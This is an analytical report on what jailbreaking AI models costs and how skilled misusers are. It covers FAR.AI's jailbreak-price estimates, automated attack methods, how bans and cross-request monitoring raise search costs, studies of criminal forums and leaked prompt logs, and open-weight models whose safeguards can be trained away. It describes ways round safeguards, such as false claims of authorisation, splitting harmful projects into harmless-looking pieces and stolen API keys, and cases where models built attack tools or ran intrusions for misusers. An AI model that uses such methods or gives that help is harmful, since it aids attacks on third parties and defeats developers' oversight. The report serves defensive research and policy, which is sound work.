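The $58 is what the team spent on random search against Grok, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks the search found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be slight variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first confirmed success, adjusting for near-duplicates. Excluding biology, the estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the subject, and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

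The two methods give different results for individual subjects. FAR.AI's announcement lists $24 for cyberattacks on Grok, the lowest price it reports, but under the second method cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok failed. The order of the models is more reliable because it stayed the same under all the settings the researchers used.

There is no average to calculate for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 would work, because a success rate of 0.3% would produce a run of failures that long only about 5% of the time:

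(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 330 combinations on average before one worked. The researchers used a limit of this kind to calculate the $14,200.

The bound is the same for both models, and for Grok's and Gemini's biology safeguards, so it can't show which of them is strongest. If FAR.AI had tested ten times as many combinations and still found nothing, the bound would have been much higher without the models being any safer.

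It also applies only to this type of search. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change according to how the target responds, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Such attacks can be particularly effective against well-defended models. In an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

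The prices cover only what the target's developer charges for each request, excluding the cost of building the toolkit and replacing banned accounts. FAR.AI says the prices measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not its market price.

### What an expert added

The expert had only half as many combinations as the random search, so the table understates the value of expertise. On Grok, about 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, which is about 12 times the success rate. On Gemini, the rates were 46% and 1.8%, a difference of about 26 times. The expert's combinations were also more likely to work in several subjects. Gleave thought this was because people are better than automated search at recognising patterns that will generalise.

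Yet this expertise would have saved an attacker less than $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, which is what it cost to find a universal jailbreak by random search. The expert also tended to do better in the same subjects as random search. Across the ten combinations of model and subject, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. On a weakly defended model, then, somebody with the toolkit can replace an expert's judgement with a few hundred dollars of extra attempts.

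Some models require even less skill to attack. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI evaluation, found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked on V4-Pro without changes.

The expert found nothing on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either. Expertise may still help against these models, because the expert had to spread the 500 combinations evenly across the main techniques and couldn't adjust them after seeing what failed, as an expert with weeks to work would.

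### The skill to build the attacker

According to FAR.AI, an ordinary web search would turn up some of the building blocks of successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes. But developers patch attacks that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues adapted most of the techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit instead of copying them. To rebuild a technique, they had to understand why it worked. The public report leaves out details that would help someone misuse the techniques, and FAR.AI offers the full version only to governments, developers and established researchers, so beginners can't get the toolkit from the leaderboard.

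An AI model can also plan the attack itself. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models try to jailbreak nine others without further supervision. They reported a success rate of 97.14% across all model combinations, though this figure does not show how well any particular target resisted. The researchers concluded that this makes jailbreaking accessible to non-experts. However, they wrote the attacking models' instructions themselves, so the result is better evidence about the skill needed during an attack than about the skill needed to set one up.

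The clearest evidence about building an attacker comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026). It reported that a fully automated method had produced universal jailbreaks against two of the strongest safeguard systems then in use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Running it cost about $330 against Anthropic's system and $210 against OpenAI's.

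Several weeks of a specialist's pay would far exceed $330, so nearly all the expense is in building the method. Packaging helps most in this situation, though the institute made it harder by withholding its code and some details of the algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI have also developed countermeasures, so the method may no longer work at those prices.

Even with a finished program, this attack would not be simple for an outsider to run. It used about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and the institute used accounts exempt from bans. Someone with ordinary accounts would need to keep replacing banned ones, a skill not reflected in the published running costs.

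### The skill to judge the answers

FAR.AI also automated part of the judging. Three AI graders checked whether an answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained the kind of detail a harmful answer would need. They agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample of 600 answers but missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks, so the leaderboard probably undercounts jailbreaks.

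None of these checks established whether the answers were correct. The human reviewers were experts in red-teaming, not in weapons or hacking. For technical requests, they asked whether an answer was specific enough for a subject expert to assess, so a detailed but wrong answer would pass.

An attacker could use similar graders to confirm that a jailbreak works without knowing whether the resulting advice is correct. A novice following laboratory instructions may discover a mistake only after weeks of work, or may blame their own technique when the instructions were wrong.

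Anthropic's severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if it produces many answers, only some of them useful, and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that this system, like Anthropic's, grades ease of deployment separately from capability.

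Attackers may need less judgement as models improve. The Cognitive Revolution describes one study in which researchers trained a model to refuse mathematics, then found that jailbreaking it cut its accuracy by up to 92%. More recent Anthropic research found that this loss almost disappears in newer models. If jailbroken answers are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, a novice has fewer errors to catch, although the model can still make its usual mistakes.

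### How bans and monitoring limit automated search

A program can keep trying long after a person would give up, so a low success rate per attempt protects a model only if something limits the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers newer models than FAR.AI's July results, puts the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical weapons requests at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts on Astra were independent, an attacker would have about a 7% chance of at least one success in five attempts and more than a 98% chance in 300. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the chance in 300 is probably lower, and a single success isn't a universal jailbreak.

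Bans make all this repetition expensive. Suppose a search takes Q queries at a price of c each, the developer's classifiers flag a share f of them, an account survives b flags, and replacing it costs a. Then

cost of search = Qc + (Qf/b) × a

The institute's search against Anthropic's system used 660,000 queries and cost $330. If classifiers had flagged half of the queries and the accounts had not been exempt from bans, the total cost would have depended almost entirely on how many accounts were banned. The table uses two account prices: the $4 that Trim's guide quoted for a black-market Claude key, and a hypothetical $50.

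| Flags before a ban | Accounts used | Total cost at $4 per account | Total cost at $50 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | $1,650 | $16,830 |
| 100 | 3,300 | $13,530 | $165,330 |
| 10 | 33,000 | $132,330 | $1,650,330 |

These numbers are illustrative, since Anthropic doesn't publish how many flags lead to a ban. But even a lenient ban policy would multiply the $330 cost several times, and a strict one would make the search too expensive for most people. Getting thousands of accounts would also take time and might attract attention.

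Gleave thinks bans are currently weak because resellers make accounts easy to replace. Anthropic has stopped people based in China from opening accounts, but he said everyone he knows there has one. He proposes a minimum deposit, which would make each replacement expensive without requiring users to prove their identity. With a $50 deposit and a ban after 100 flags, an attacker in the example above would use about 10 cents of each deposit before losing the account. A deposit does less against stolen accounts, because the victim has already paid it.

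Monitoring across many requests can stop a search sooner. Comparing messages can reveal that the latest one closely resembles thousands already blocked, which a classifier that checks each message separately can't detect. It may also link accounts that are taking part in the same search. The UK AI Security Institute recommends this kind of monitoring because better classifiers alone may not stop its own attack method.

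Strong safeguards make monitoring more effective because they force a longer search, which gives the developer more to notice. In FAR.AI's tests, a random search needed about 16 combinations per universal jailbreak on Grok and 56 on Gemini. On Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, it would probably need more than 330. An attacker might jailbreak a weakly protected model before any pattern became obvious.

Cross-request monitoring offers less protection once someone has found a jailbreak. A person who receives the finished jailbreak may need only a few dozen requests, which could look like ordinary use. In the earlier cost-per-user formula, monitoring therefore mainly raises F, the cost of discovery, and has much less effect on m, the cost to each later user.

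### What happens as AI gets cheaper

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of searching for jailbreaks fell at the same rate, and safeguards and query limits did not change, a $14,000 search would cost about $1,080 a year later and $83 a year after that. The $14,000 is a lower bound, so these figures would be too.

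Safeguards will probably keep improving. Anthropic released two upgrades to Fable 5 within six months, and a developer can patch whole families of attacks in that time. Gleave doubted for a decade that anyone could make AI systems robust to deliberate attack. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long conversation, but he is less optimistic about requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses.

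Epoch AI's figure also differs from the cost of an attack. It falls largely because newer, cheaper models match the scores of older ones, whereas an attacker must pay the developer's price for the model under attack. A cheaper model with the same abilities would serve the attacker just as well, but it might have better safeguards.

Cheaper computing wouldn't make accounts cheaper. With a ban after 100 flags and accounts at $4 each, the institute's search would cost $13,530, including only $330 for queries. Cutting the price of queries 13-fold would save about $305, or 2%. A better automated attacker would be a bigger threat than cheaper computing. If it needed half as many queries, it would also lose half as many accounts, so the total cost would halve.

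## How skilled are the people who misuse models?

Hardening depends on the premise that most would-be misusers can't get past a model's safeguards themselves. Red-teaming can't establish this, because the people who do it are experts. Better evidence comes from what misusers write on criminal forums, from records of their conversations with AI models, and from the accounts that developers ban.

### What forum users write about AI

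In March 2026, Hughes and colleagues published a study based on CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched the collection for AI-related words and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Many of these threads had little to do with AI, since the search words included "model" and "prompt".

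The researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics a statistical model had identified. A language model picked the other 2,603 as discussions of AI-assisted coding or hacking. About a fifth of its choices were irrelevant, and it was nearly always wrong about finer distinctions, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. Still, most of the threads the researchers read came from people interested in coding with AI, so beginners who had used it to become capable hackers should have been easy to find.

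Beginners got more use out of the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums than out of chatbots. People who could already program said chatbots saved them time, mostly in their ordinary jobs and hobby projects. One user warned that without a basic grasp of code, "you won't know what part of the code broke". When somebody posted a tutorial on using the Chinese model DeepSeek to hide malware from antivirus software, another user replied that a threat analyst would celebrate if the next generation of malware looked like that. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability.

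AI was more useful for schemes that involve little programming, such as filling spam websites with articles, selling hastily made ebooks and running romance scams. Even these took a lot of manual work, and many users reported poor returns.

Safeguards also frustrated forum users. Jailbreaks were easy to find at first, but from late 2024 they were hard to find and soon stopped working. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hinder large-scale misuse by beginners by adding friction and cost, although a motivated person can get around them. They also suggest tracking what sellers charge for forbidden material. In 2023 one seller offered fake nude images of real people for $1 each, which implies that some customers couldn't easily make them themselves.

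Much of the study's argument rests on what people didn't write. The researchers reason that if AI were turning beginners into capable hackers, some would boast about it and others would sell the tools or write guides. But when discussion of mass-produced articles declined after an early peak, they took this as a sign of success, because people whose methods work have less to talk about. Silence could therefore mean either failure or success. However, the article writers shared results before the discussion declined, and the researchers saw nothing similar for hacking. Their interpretation is reasonable, but they could easily have missed a small group that succeeded in private.

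The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of the study, says most cybercriminals lack the skills or resources for real innovation. That supports the premise behind hardening, although inventing a new kind of crime takes more skill than getting a chatbot to answer.

A smaller study found more expertise. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examined 163 conversations from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, including some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers rated 39.9% of the conversations as showing low technical expertise, 28.2% medium and 31.9% high. A high rating meant that contributors understood how AI systems work and seemed able to build new tools with them.

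These percentages describe whole conversations, not individual people. Each conversation had about ten contributors on average, so one expert could raise the rating of a thread full of beginners. Dupont and colleagues also left out discussions of sexual images because these came mainly from low-level forums. Leaving them out probably made the sample look more expert.

Even on Exploit.in, which the researchers class as an elite forum, one user offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak, and another replied that Claude was hard to jailbreak. Experienced criminals evidently don't always know how to get past safeguards, though their experience may help them find someone who does.

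### What recovered prompt logs show

Prompt logs record what people actually asked an AI to do, whereas people describing their AI use on forums may exaggerate. Programs such as the AI coding assistant Claude Code leave these logs on the user's computer. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of logs from criminals and other suspicious users. The researchers found the logs online because the users had exposed them by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

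Talos concluded that safeguards gave little protection. It found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most of the time, a user claimed to have permission for the work and the model went ahead without proof. This happened across different companies' models. Talos doesn't say how many people or conversations it studied, so we can't calculate how often this happened.

Claims of permission are hard for developers to handle because many are true. Companies pay security professionals to break into their systems, and Talos judged that one of the heaviest users in its logs was probably a legitimate researcher. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support this kind of work.

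People's results depended largely on the skill they already had. One user, who seemed to know little about programming, wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The user claimed to be testing the defences of a home network, and after some back and forth the model built the tool. The user then asked for help with bots that weren't connecting properly, and appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. From then on the model's replies included objections, but it had already supplied the basic tool.

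Those refusals came too late to prevent the tool from being built, but they still hindered this user. Someone who can't program has to return to the model for every repair, and it may refuse each time. An experienced programmer could have finished the first version alone.

The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into organisations, were far more capable. They set up more than a dozen specialised AI agents, which could carry out an attack from reconnaissance to establishing long-term access without human help. Over several months they broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no evidence of a model refusing. The operators had designed the whole system in advance, so they didn't depend on a model to tell them what to do next.

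Several of the other people in the logs had intermediate skill and knew their own line of work better than they knew programming, as these three cases show.

| Activity | Skill at running it | Skill at programming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending bulk email to find active addresses | Intermediate to advanced | Novice to intermediate | A working system whose messages kept failing a check that email providers use |
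| Stealing passwords and keys through React2Shell, a publicly known flaw in web software | Intermediate | Novice to intermediate | Data from 54 targets, with 9,180 hosts on the target list |
| Mining cryptocurrency on strangers' computers | Intermediate | Novice to intermediate | Up to 582 connected miners |

Talos couldn't link AI directly to the mining tools, although the same person used AI to run their servers. In the other two cases AI did much of the programming, but the person's own knowledge still mattered. The email operator understood how providers judge senders and noticed when the AI's statistics were implausible. In one report, all 2,050 messages had supposedly arrived, which someone new to bulk email might have believed. The operator then made the AI investigate its own mistakes.

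Hughes and colleagues largely agree with Talos about skill. They argue that programming is a fairly minor part of most cybercrime, which depends more on organisation, business sense and managing customers. A model that can program is therefore most helpful to people who already have those other abilities.

Inexperienced users also seem to have met more refusals in the logs. One person kept asking for critical flaws of every kind without suggesting where to look, and often got replies demanding proof of authorisation. Sometimes the person only had to repeat that the work was for a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. This barrier was very low, but still higher than the one the operators of Hephaestus faced.

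### Cases that developers have reported

Developers can see how people use their models, including people who never post on a forum. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them range from a lone activist to professional criminals and state spies. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

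The activist was a French speaker who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that this one person had broken into at least 14. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs many websites. The person also used Claude to build a search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement, and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data.

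Anthropic presents this as a case of AI closing the gap between low-level activists and advanced attackers, but says little about how skilled the activist was beforehand. The activist tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. A complete beginner probably wouldn't think of that, although Claude could have suggested it. Anthropic doesn't describe a jailbreak. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, so the requests appeared to come from legitimate customers.

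Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, had more obvious criminal experience. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. In another intrusion, attackers went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says the operators may very often not have understood the systems they were attacking. They set a goal and left Claude to work out the details, but they already knew which data was valuable and how to sell it or use it for extortion. They also used stolen API keys for some of the attacks.

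The most skilled group in the cyber cases was probably a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It had its own malware for Windows, a kit for breaking into phones and a platform for imitating government websites. Claude mostly made the group faster. When security software detected one of the group's tools, AI agents changed the tool until it escaped detection, which would once have taken programmers' time. Humans stepped in mainly to refine this automated work. Anthropic acknowledges that the group used Claude throughout its operations, but doesn't explain how the group got past the safeguards.

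A person's status can be a misleading guide to their skill. Two members of a Chinese espionage operation were undergraduates, but they were studying in a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company. Their group used automated research into network equipment to find more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.

Safeguards had a measurable effect in the case of an Iranian who built surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the person asked for smaller pieces that looked harmless on their own. An attacker needs to understand a project fairly well to divide it up, so this workaround still requires some skill, though mostly in software rather than in jailbreaking.

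CyberScoop summarised Anthropic's report as saying that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. The cases are good evidence that one person can now do work that used to take a team, but weaker evidence that the person needs no relevant experience, because Anthropic gives few details about what its attackers could do without Claude. Hughes and colleagues argue that alarming claims about AI can promote the technology by making it look more powerful, so a developer may have mixed motives for emphasising how much its model helped.

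### Misuse that requires no jailbreak

OpenAI's earlier reports describe less dramatic uses. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found people adding AI to the way they already worked, including an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to be more efficient and make fewer mistakes. CyberScoop noted that AI had long been improving established hacking methods rather than creating new ones. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly found that misusers typically combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts.

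Some of the requests are harmless in themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages that sounded less obviously foreign. A model can't easily tell such a request from an honest person's, so the scammer may never trigger a safeguard.

A network of fake dating apps operated on a much larger scale. Anthropic found that a studio in China had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and the model stayed in character in almost every conversation that Anthropic sampled. The studio needed people who could build apps, hide them from app store reviewers and recruit workers for video calls, but it didn't need anyone who could jailbreak a model.

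The records wouldn't show whether someone who misuses AI in this way is good at getting past safeguards. Making jailbreaks harder would do nothing to stop them.

### Skill among banned accounts

Individual cases can't show how skill and danger are related among misusers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked at 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm.

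The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. But they also saw more people of low and medium skill asking for help with live break-ins, whereas earlier users had mostly wanted help preparing for them.

Technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. The risk score originally included skill, so the researchers removed it and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the remaining score.

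What people used the model for was more informative. Of the 832 account holders, 560 sought help developing malware, which was so common that it was a poor indicator of how dangerous they were. Only 54 used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

These results don't necessarily contradict Talos's conclusion that prior skill largely determines what people achieve, because the two analyses measured different things. Talos looked at how well people's tools and operations worked. Guru and colleagues scored how concerning the activity was, and they say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A beginner who gets a model to write dangerous but unreliable malware could score highly and still accomplish little.

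The choice of accounts may also have weakened the correlation. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail about their activities to classify. Someone who asked a few clumsy questions, got nowhere and left would probably have been left out. If many unskilled people were excluded this way, the ones who remained would look more dangerous than unskilled people in general.

Building a system around the model takes a different skill that a list of hacking techniques doesn't capture. A suspected state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100 while using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. It stood out because it had connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools and let the model run attacks by itself. Anthropic found that by September 2026 several groups were using publicly available programs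 that do much of the same work and supply much of the expertise needed to build such a system.

### Scientists and biological misuse

Anthropic's biological safeguards are aimed mainly at people without advanced training. But the five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report all involve working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm, but it was concerned because their research could also help someone make a weapon, and because they hid who or where they were in order to use Claude.

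One scientist spent weeks using Claude to plan research on bird flu that could have made the virus more dangerous to mammals. Classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help. In another case, somebody used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

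Two more scientists worked on toxins, and the classifiers hardly interfered. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifiers were built to keep novices from developing known weapons, and these were experts studying new compounds. A skill barrier offers little protection against such users, who already had the expertise to use the answers and could truthfully describe their work as legitimate. Anthropic argues that safe access to such abilities will require checking users' identities.

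The company points out that openly stating a malicious purpose often suggests a lack of sophistication. So the people a classifier can identify most easily may also be the least able to carry out a biological attack.

These five cases don't show that most biological misusers are scientists. Anthropic picked them to illustrate difficult decisions, so it had little reason to include a novice whose first question triggers a classifier. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That review looked for institutions, so it wouldn't have found an amateur working alone.

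### Why the evidence conflicts

The sources cover different people at different times, and each leaves out people who matter.

| Source | Period | Who appears | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to December 2025 | People who post on open forums | Closed groups and people who keep their methods private |
| Dupont and colleagues | January to July 2025 | People who post on 21 forums, some of them restricted | People who don't share valuable knowledge |
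| Cisco Talos | Published in August 2026 | People who left their logs exposed | Careful users |
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | Banned Claude users with well-documented activity | Users whom Anthropic didn't catch, or who gave up early |
| Anthropic | December 2025 to August 2026 | People behind notable cases on Claude | Typical misusers and people who used only other models |

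Timing probably explains some of the disagreement. Hughes and colleagues' data end in 2025, and they allow that a major change could come in 2026. Many of their threads date from when people copied code out of a chatbot and tried to run it themselves. The Talos logs come largely from coding assistants that can run commands, read the errors and try again. A beginner who can't fix broken code gets much further with an assistant that fixes it, even if they still don't know what to build.

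Forums also overrepresent people who like to talk. Dupont and colleagues warn that skilled criminals may keep their best methods to themselves, and that some apparent criminals are undercover security analysts. The secrecy makes forum users look less skilled than criminals in general, while the analysts could make them look more skilled. Neither study can establish how large these effects are.

Talos's sample has a different bias, because the people in it were careless enough to expose their own records. They may be worse than average at hiding, but they aren't necessarily worse at other things. The operators of Hephaestus, for example, were evidently capable and still left evidence behind.

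The sources disagree most about safeguards, partly because they cover different ways of getting past them. Forum users often wanted jailbreaks to make a chatbot answer openly criminal questions, and those jailbreaks kept failing. Many people in the Talos logs presented their work as legitimate security testing, which models are supposed to help with. A safeguard can be fairly good at stopping openly criminal requests but poor at stopping those presented as security testing.

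These sources can't show how many people the safeguards stopped. Suppose researchers find 100 people who obtained harmful help, 40 of them beginners. If safeguards stop half of all beginners, 80 beginners must have tried, but if they stop 99%, 4,000 must have tried. The researchers would find the same 40 beginners in both cases, so they can learn very little about how well the barrier works from the mix of skill among successful misusers.

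Most of this evidence also concerns models with weaker protection than Fable 5, which may be much harder to misuse.

Anthropic saw one group give up on Fable 5, though it doesn't say how many people tried to use the model for cyberattacks and failed. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, were collecting answers to hacking problems from leading American models to train their own. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfered so much that they switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. They were professional AI developers, so safeguards can deter skilled people as well as novices, at least when an easier model is available.

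## Where do people go when a hardened model refuses them?

A model's refusal prevents misuse only if the person can't get equivalent help elsewhere. When a blocked offender moves to another place, target or method, criminologists call it displacement. Someone refused by Claude or ChatGPT can try a hosted model with weaker safeguards, run an open-weight model, go back to web search and ordinary hacking tools, or give up. The Zhipu employees who left Fable 5 for an older Claude model and a competitor's model took the first option, although they were professionals.

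### Hosted models with weaker safeguards

Trying another hosted model is usually the easiest option. It takes no hardware or technical knowledge, and the new model may be nearly as capable, since some leading developers defend their models weakly. For example, Grok 4.5 was far easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 in FAR.AI's tests.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models answered 8%. Relying on one common technique may exaggerate the difference, because American developers could already have blocked it while their models remained vulnerable to others.

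CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was harder to misuse. The testers wrote 30 plainly malicious hacking requests and tried them first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

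However, GLM-5.2 never refused in ten longer exploit-development tasks, none of which stated a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured how detailed the biology answers were but not whether they were correct.

The American models had their classifiers switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's own servers with only its built-in refusals. The comparison is fair for a misuser who downloads GLM-5.2, but Z.ai's hosted version may block more requests. CAISI also didn't test copies with the refusals removed, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

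### Why open-weight safeguards don't last

A developer can release a classifier alongside an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out. Refusal training is harder to remove because it changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But anyone with the parameters can change them again by training the model further. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make the work laborious.

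Most misusers don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone who downloads one of these needs to know how to run a model but not how to alter it.

Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month, because the copies are on other people's machines.

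A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns what a misuser wants. Casper and colleagues report that this has substantially reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology. This approach seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Leaving out hacking material is particularly difficult because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

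In October 2026, before a planned open-weight release, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training data and practice environments of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?* (Raj, 2026), Moonshot found that the model's score on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws fell only from 90.5% to 81%.

### How far open-weight models trail

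Using external data, UK AISI put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in December 2025. CAISI and Epoch AI both published estimates of the gap in general ability in May 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, measures the gap in hacking ability. The most recent estimate, from October, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and also covers hacking.

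| Published | Source | What it compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | UK AISI | General ability | 4–8 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability of the best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
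| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

How far DeepSeek's V4 Pro appears to trail American models depends on the benchmarks used. On the ones DeepSeek chose to report, it matched American models that were about two months old. On a set that CAISI committed to in advance, which included some that aren't public, it matched only GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's estimate is probably closer to the truth, because a developer can't tune a model to questions it hasn't seen.

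The gap also depends on the length of the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, though they more closely resemble what an attacker would want a model to do.

A few months can make a large difference to what a model can do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's July model on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models produced such exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American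 models.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. If attempts were independent, ten attempts with Kimi K3 would give an attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulation had no defenders, but on a real network a failed attempt might alert them.

These results also overstate what a misuser loses by switching to Kimi K3. The testers turned off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, which the public can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so a misuser may get more help from it than from a stronger model that refuses.

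Open-weight models have improved since. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Roughly $1,000 is a low price for a browser exploit, given that renting the Neutrino exploit kit cost $7,000 a month in 2016. Researchers ran the work, though, so it didn't test whether beginners could do the same.

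If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind closed ones in hacking, then around the turn of the year they will reach the level closed models had in June 2026, when Fable 5 came out. But the gap could change. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, and it warned that its results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

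Even a temporary lead over unprotected models is useful. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and misusers being able to use it cheaply. If the strongest models are well defended during that time, people can fix software and make other preparations before an equally capable unprotected model appears.

### The cost of running an open-weight model

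Using an open-weight model through its developer's own service is often cheaper than using the closed model it replaces. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long run of its simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, so the saving is smaller than it looks. AISI ran the open-weight models outside their developers' services, so its actual costs may have differed.

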